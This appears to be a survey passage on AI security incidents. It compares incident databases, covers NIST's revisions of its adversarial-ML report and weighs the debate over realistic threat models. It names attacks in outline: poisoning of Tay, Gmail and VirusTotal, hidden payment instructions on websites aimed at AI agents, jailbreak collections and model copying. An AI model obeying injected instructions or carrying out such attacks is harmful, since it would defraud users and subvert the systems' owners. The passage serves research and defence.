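Some databases of incidents have many more entries, but not all of the entries are attacks. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compare nine of these databases, with sizes as of July 2026. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,500, but both include accidents and unethical uses of AI. Huntr and AIRD, which deal only with security, each hold more than 2,000 reproducible reports submitted by registered users. Some others are far smaller, such as ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, which has 31 case studies.

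In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues combined published reports with cases they had gathered themselves to make another small collection, with 32 incidents. Many happened because somebody had neglected ordinary security or privacy precautions. The published reports tended to leave out important facts about the company and what it used the AI for, so it was often impossible to work out what the attackers wanted.

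The size of a database also depends on what it counts. Bieringer and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, from incidents, in which an attack affects a system and leads to harm. EchoLeak was a vulnerability by this definition, since nobody is known to have used it against a victim. A website whose hidden payment instructions have never fooled an agent also counts as a vulnerability, even though a criminal clearly wrote them. A count of incidents therefore leaves out failed attempts, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure how many people tried to exploit them. Neither count can be converted into the other, because one weakness may lead to many incidents and one incident may involve several weaknesses.

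Most of the databases rely on press reports rather than accounts from the organisations that were attacked, so they are more likely to include attacks that the public can see. Tay insulted people in public, for example, while a bank has no reason to tell journalists that someone evaded its fraud detector. Researchers publish their successful attacks as part of their job, so the databases probably overrepresent these demonstrations, along with attacks on well-known companies.

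Oprea and Vassilev took five examples from ATLAS for the 2025 edition of their NIST report. Four are evasion attacks by researchers, two of them against the Cylance and Proofpoint products. In the other two, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported evading a detector for the traffic between malware and its controllers, and another for the web addresses that networks of infected computers generate automatically. The fifth is a real poisoning incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shows how antivirus programs classify them. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which made classifiers that learn from such samples mislabel it. These examples show that a "case study" in ATLAS does not necessarily involve a criminal, though five cases chosen by NIST are little guide to the proportions in the other 26.

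The edition's short list of real poisoning attacks includes those on Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal. Oprea and Vassilev say that attackers sent millions of emails in several large campaigns to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and get other malicious messages past it. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them after release, which is when the attacks began. Poisoning such a system is much easier than getting into the training data of a model that its owner trains only once.

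The next table gives the clearest hostile use of each kind of attack, along with the main reason for caution.

| Attack | Clearest hostile use | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Altered phishing pages, identity fraud | Simple tricks, some of which don't attack a model |
| Data poisoning | Gmail, VirusTotal, Tay | Few cases, and the effect on the model is often unclear |
| Malicious model files | Over 100 files on Hugging Face | Ordinary malware, not learned behaviour |
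| Learned backdoors | No clear case | Very hard to notice |
| Model copying | Millions of exchanges with Claude | The accusers hold most of the evidence |
| Membership inference and data extraction | No clear case | The victim is unlikely to find out |
| Jailbreaks | Public collections of working prompts | Nobody has measured the harm |
| Indirect prompt injection | Payment instructions hidden on websites | No confirmed payment |

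The lack of a clear case of a backdoor or privacy attack is only weak evidence that none has happened, since victims are unlikely to notice either. Regulation may lead to better records of other attacks. The EU's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose AI to report serious incidents, and Bieringer and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to reduce the dependence on the press. In late 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, chose the researchers' scheme for describing incidents as the basis of a standard. When the researchers tested the scheme, different people generally classified an incident the same way, but ChatGPT was not much use, so people will have to do most of the classification by hand. Rules about serious incidents will miss most attacks that fail, and probably most of those that do minor damage.

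### How NIST revised its answer

The 2023 draft covered chatbots in about a page at the end. The final edition, published in January 2024, divided the subject into predictive AI and generative AI and gave each its own set of attacks. By March 2025, the generative half had sections on supply chains, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. The list of authors had also grown to include two people from Cisco and one each from the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security.

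The 2025 edition added misuse to the familiar attack goals of compromising availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse means getting a model to do something its owner has tried to prevent, as in a jailbreak. In the edition's index, Oprea and Vassilev list direct prompt injection under all four goals but indirect injection under all except misuse, because the victim of an indirect injection is the person using the assistant. Supply chain attacks appear in both halves of the index. In 2020, none of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had ranked them first.

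A list like this index can also go out of date quickly. The index lists model extraction as an attack on predictive AI but not on generative AI. Eleven months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were accusing Chinese companies of copying their chatbots on a large scale. As of November 2026, NIST's page for the edition had two notes about corrections, both from spring 2025, and no newer version.

It is hard to tell how much the public's answers to NIST's question contributed to these changes. Oprea and Vassilev thank the people and organisations that commented on the draft and call their comments and suggested references "essential", but don't name the commenters or say which attacks they proposed. Like the draft, the edition doesn't rank the attacks, so readers still have to work out for themselves which one to defend against first.

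### The dispute over realistic threat models

Critics of the field think it has spent too much effort on attackers who hardly exist. Grosse and colleagues make this case in their 2023 survey. They cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data and three allowed even more. Practitioners rarely drew a share in that range from public sources, and usually took either none of their data or a large part of it from them. Apruzzese and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the field's attention to gradients after studying phishing pages.

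In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the way researchers earn recognition encourages this. A paper on an attack only has to show that one system fails once, while a paper on a defence has to show that no attack succeeds. Researchers also tend to test attacks under easy conditions. In federated learning, for example, a dishonest server can try to reconstruct a participant's data from the update it receives. This works best when the participant computed the update from a single example, but real participants normally use many.

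Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 broad reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Much of this difference depends on the reviews' topics. The most lopsided review, which cited more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper, was about black-box attacks. Several leading AI conferences published more of the defence papers than of the attack papers, but at the four main security conferences, attack papers were about two to three and a half times as common as defence papers. Some companies may also have defences that they prefer not to describe in public.

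The opposing view is that researchers have to study the worst case before attackers exploit it. Zhang considers the objection that a field that still doesn't understand its main threats may be right to spend more time on attacks. NIST defended white-box attacks on similar grounds. The record of broken defences supports this argument, since a defence tested only against realistic attackers may fail when an attacker tries harder. Even Grosse and colleagues, who want more practical research, found that the assumptions behind all six attacks they examined were true of at least some systems. They also warn against relying on a low query limit for security, because the owner can change it at any time.

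Indirect prompt injection is the best argument for early research. When Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in February 2023, most of the assistants they warned about were mock-ups, and a critic could fairly have called the threat model unrealistic. Three years later, companies were selling such assistants and people were hiding payment instructions on websites. By contrast, researchers have studied gradient attacks on images since 2013, and there is still very little sign that criminals compute them. Indirect prompt injection needed only a web page and a product that companies were eager to build, while gradient attacks had to compete with simpler tricks that already worked. An attack's novelty in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its future use, and it is probably better to ask what the attacker would otherwise do.

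*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) tries to make that judgement more systematic. It describes a tool for owners who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that person could access and how much damage an attack would do. The tool combines the answers with published success rates to score and rank the possible attacks. In tests on six systems, including one for email security, experts largely agreed with its rankings. But if published attacks were tested under easier conditions than real attackers face, as the critics say, the success rates will be too high and so will some of the scores. The experts may not have noticed this error, because they had presumably read the same papers.
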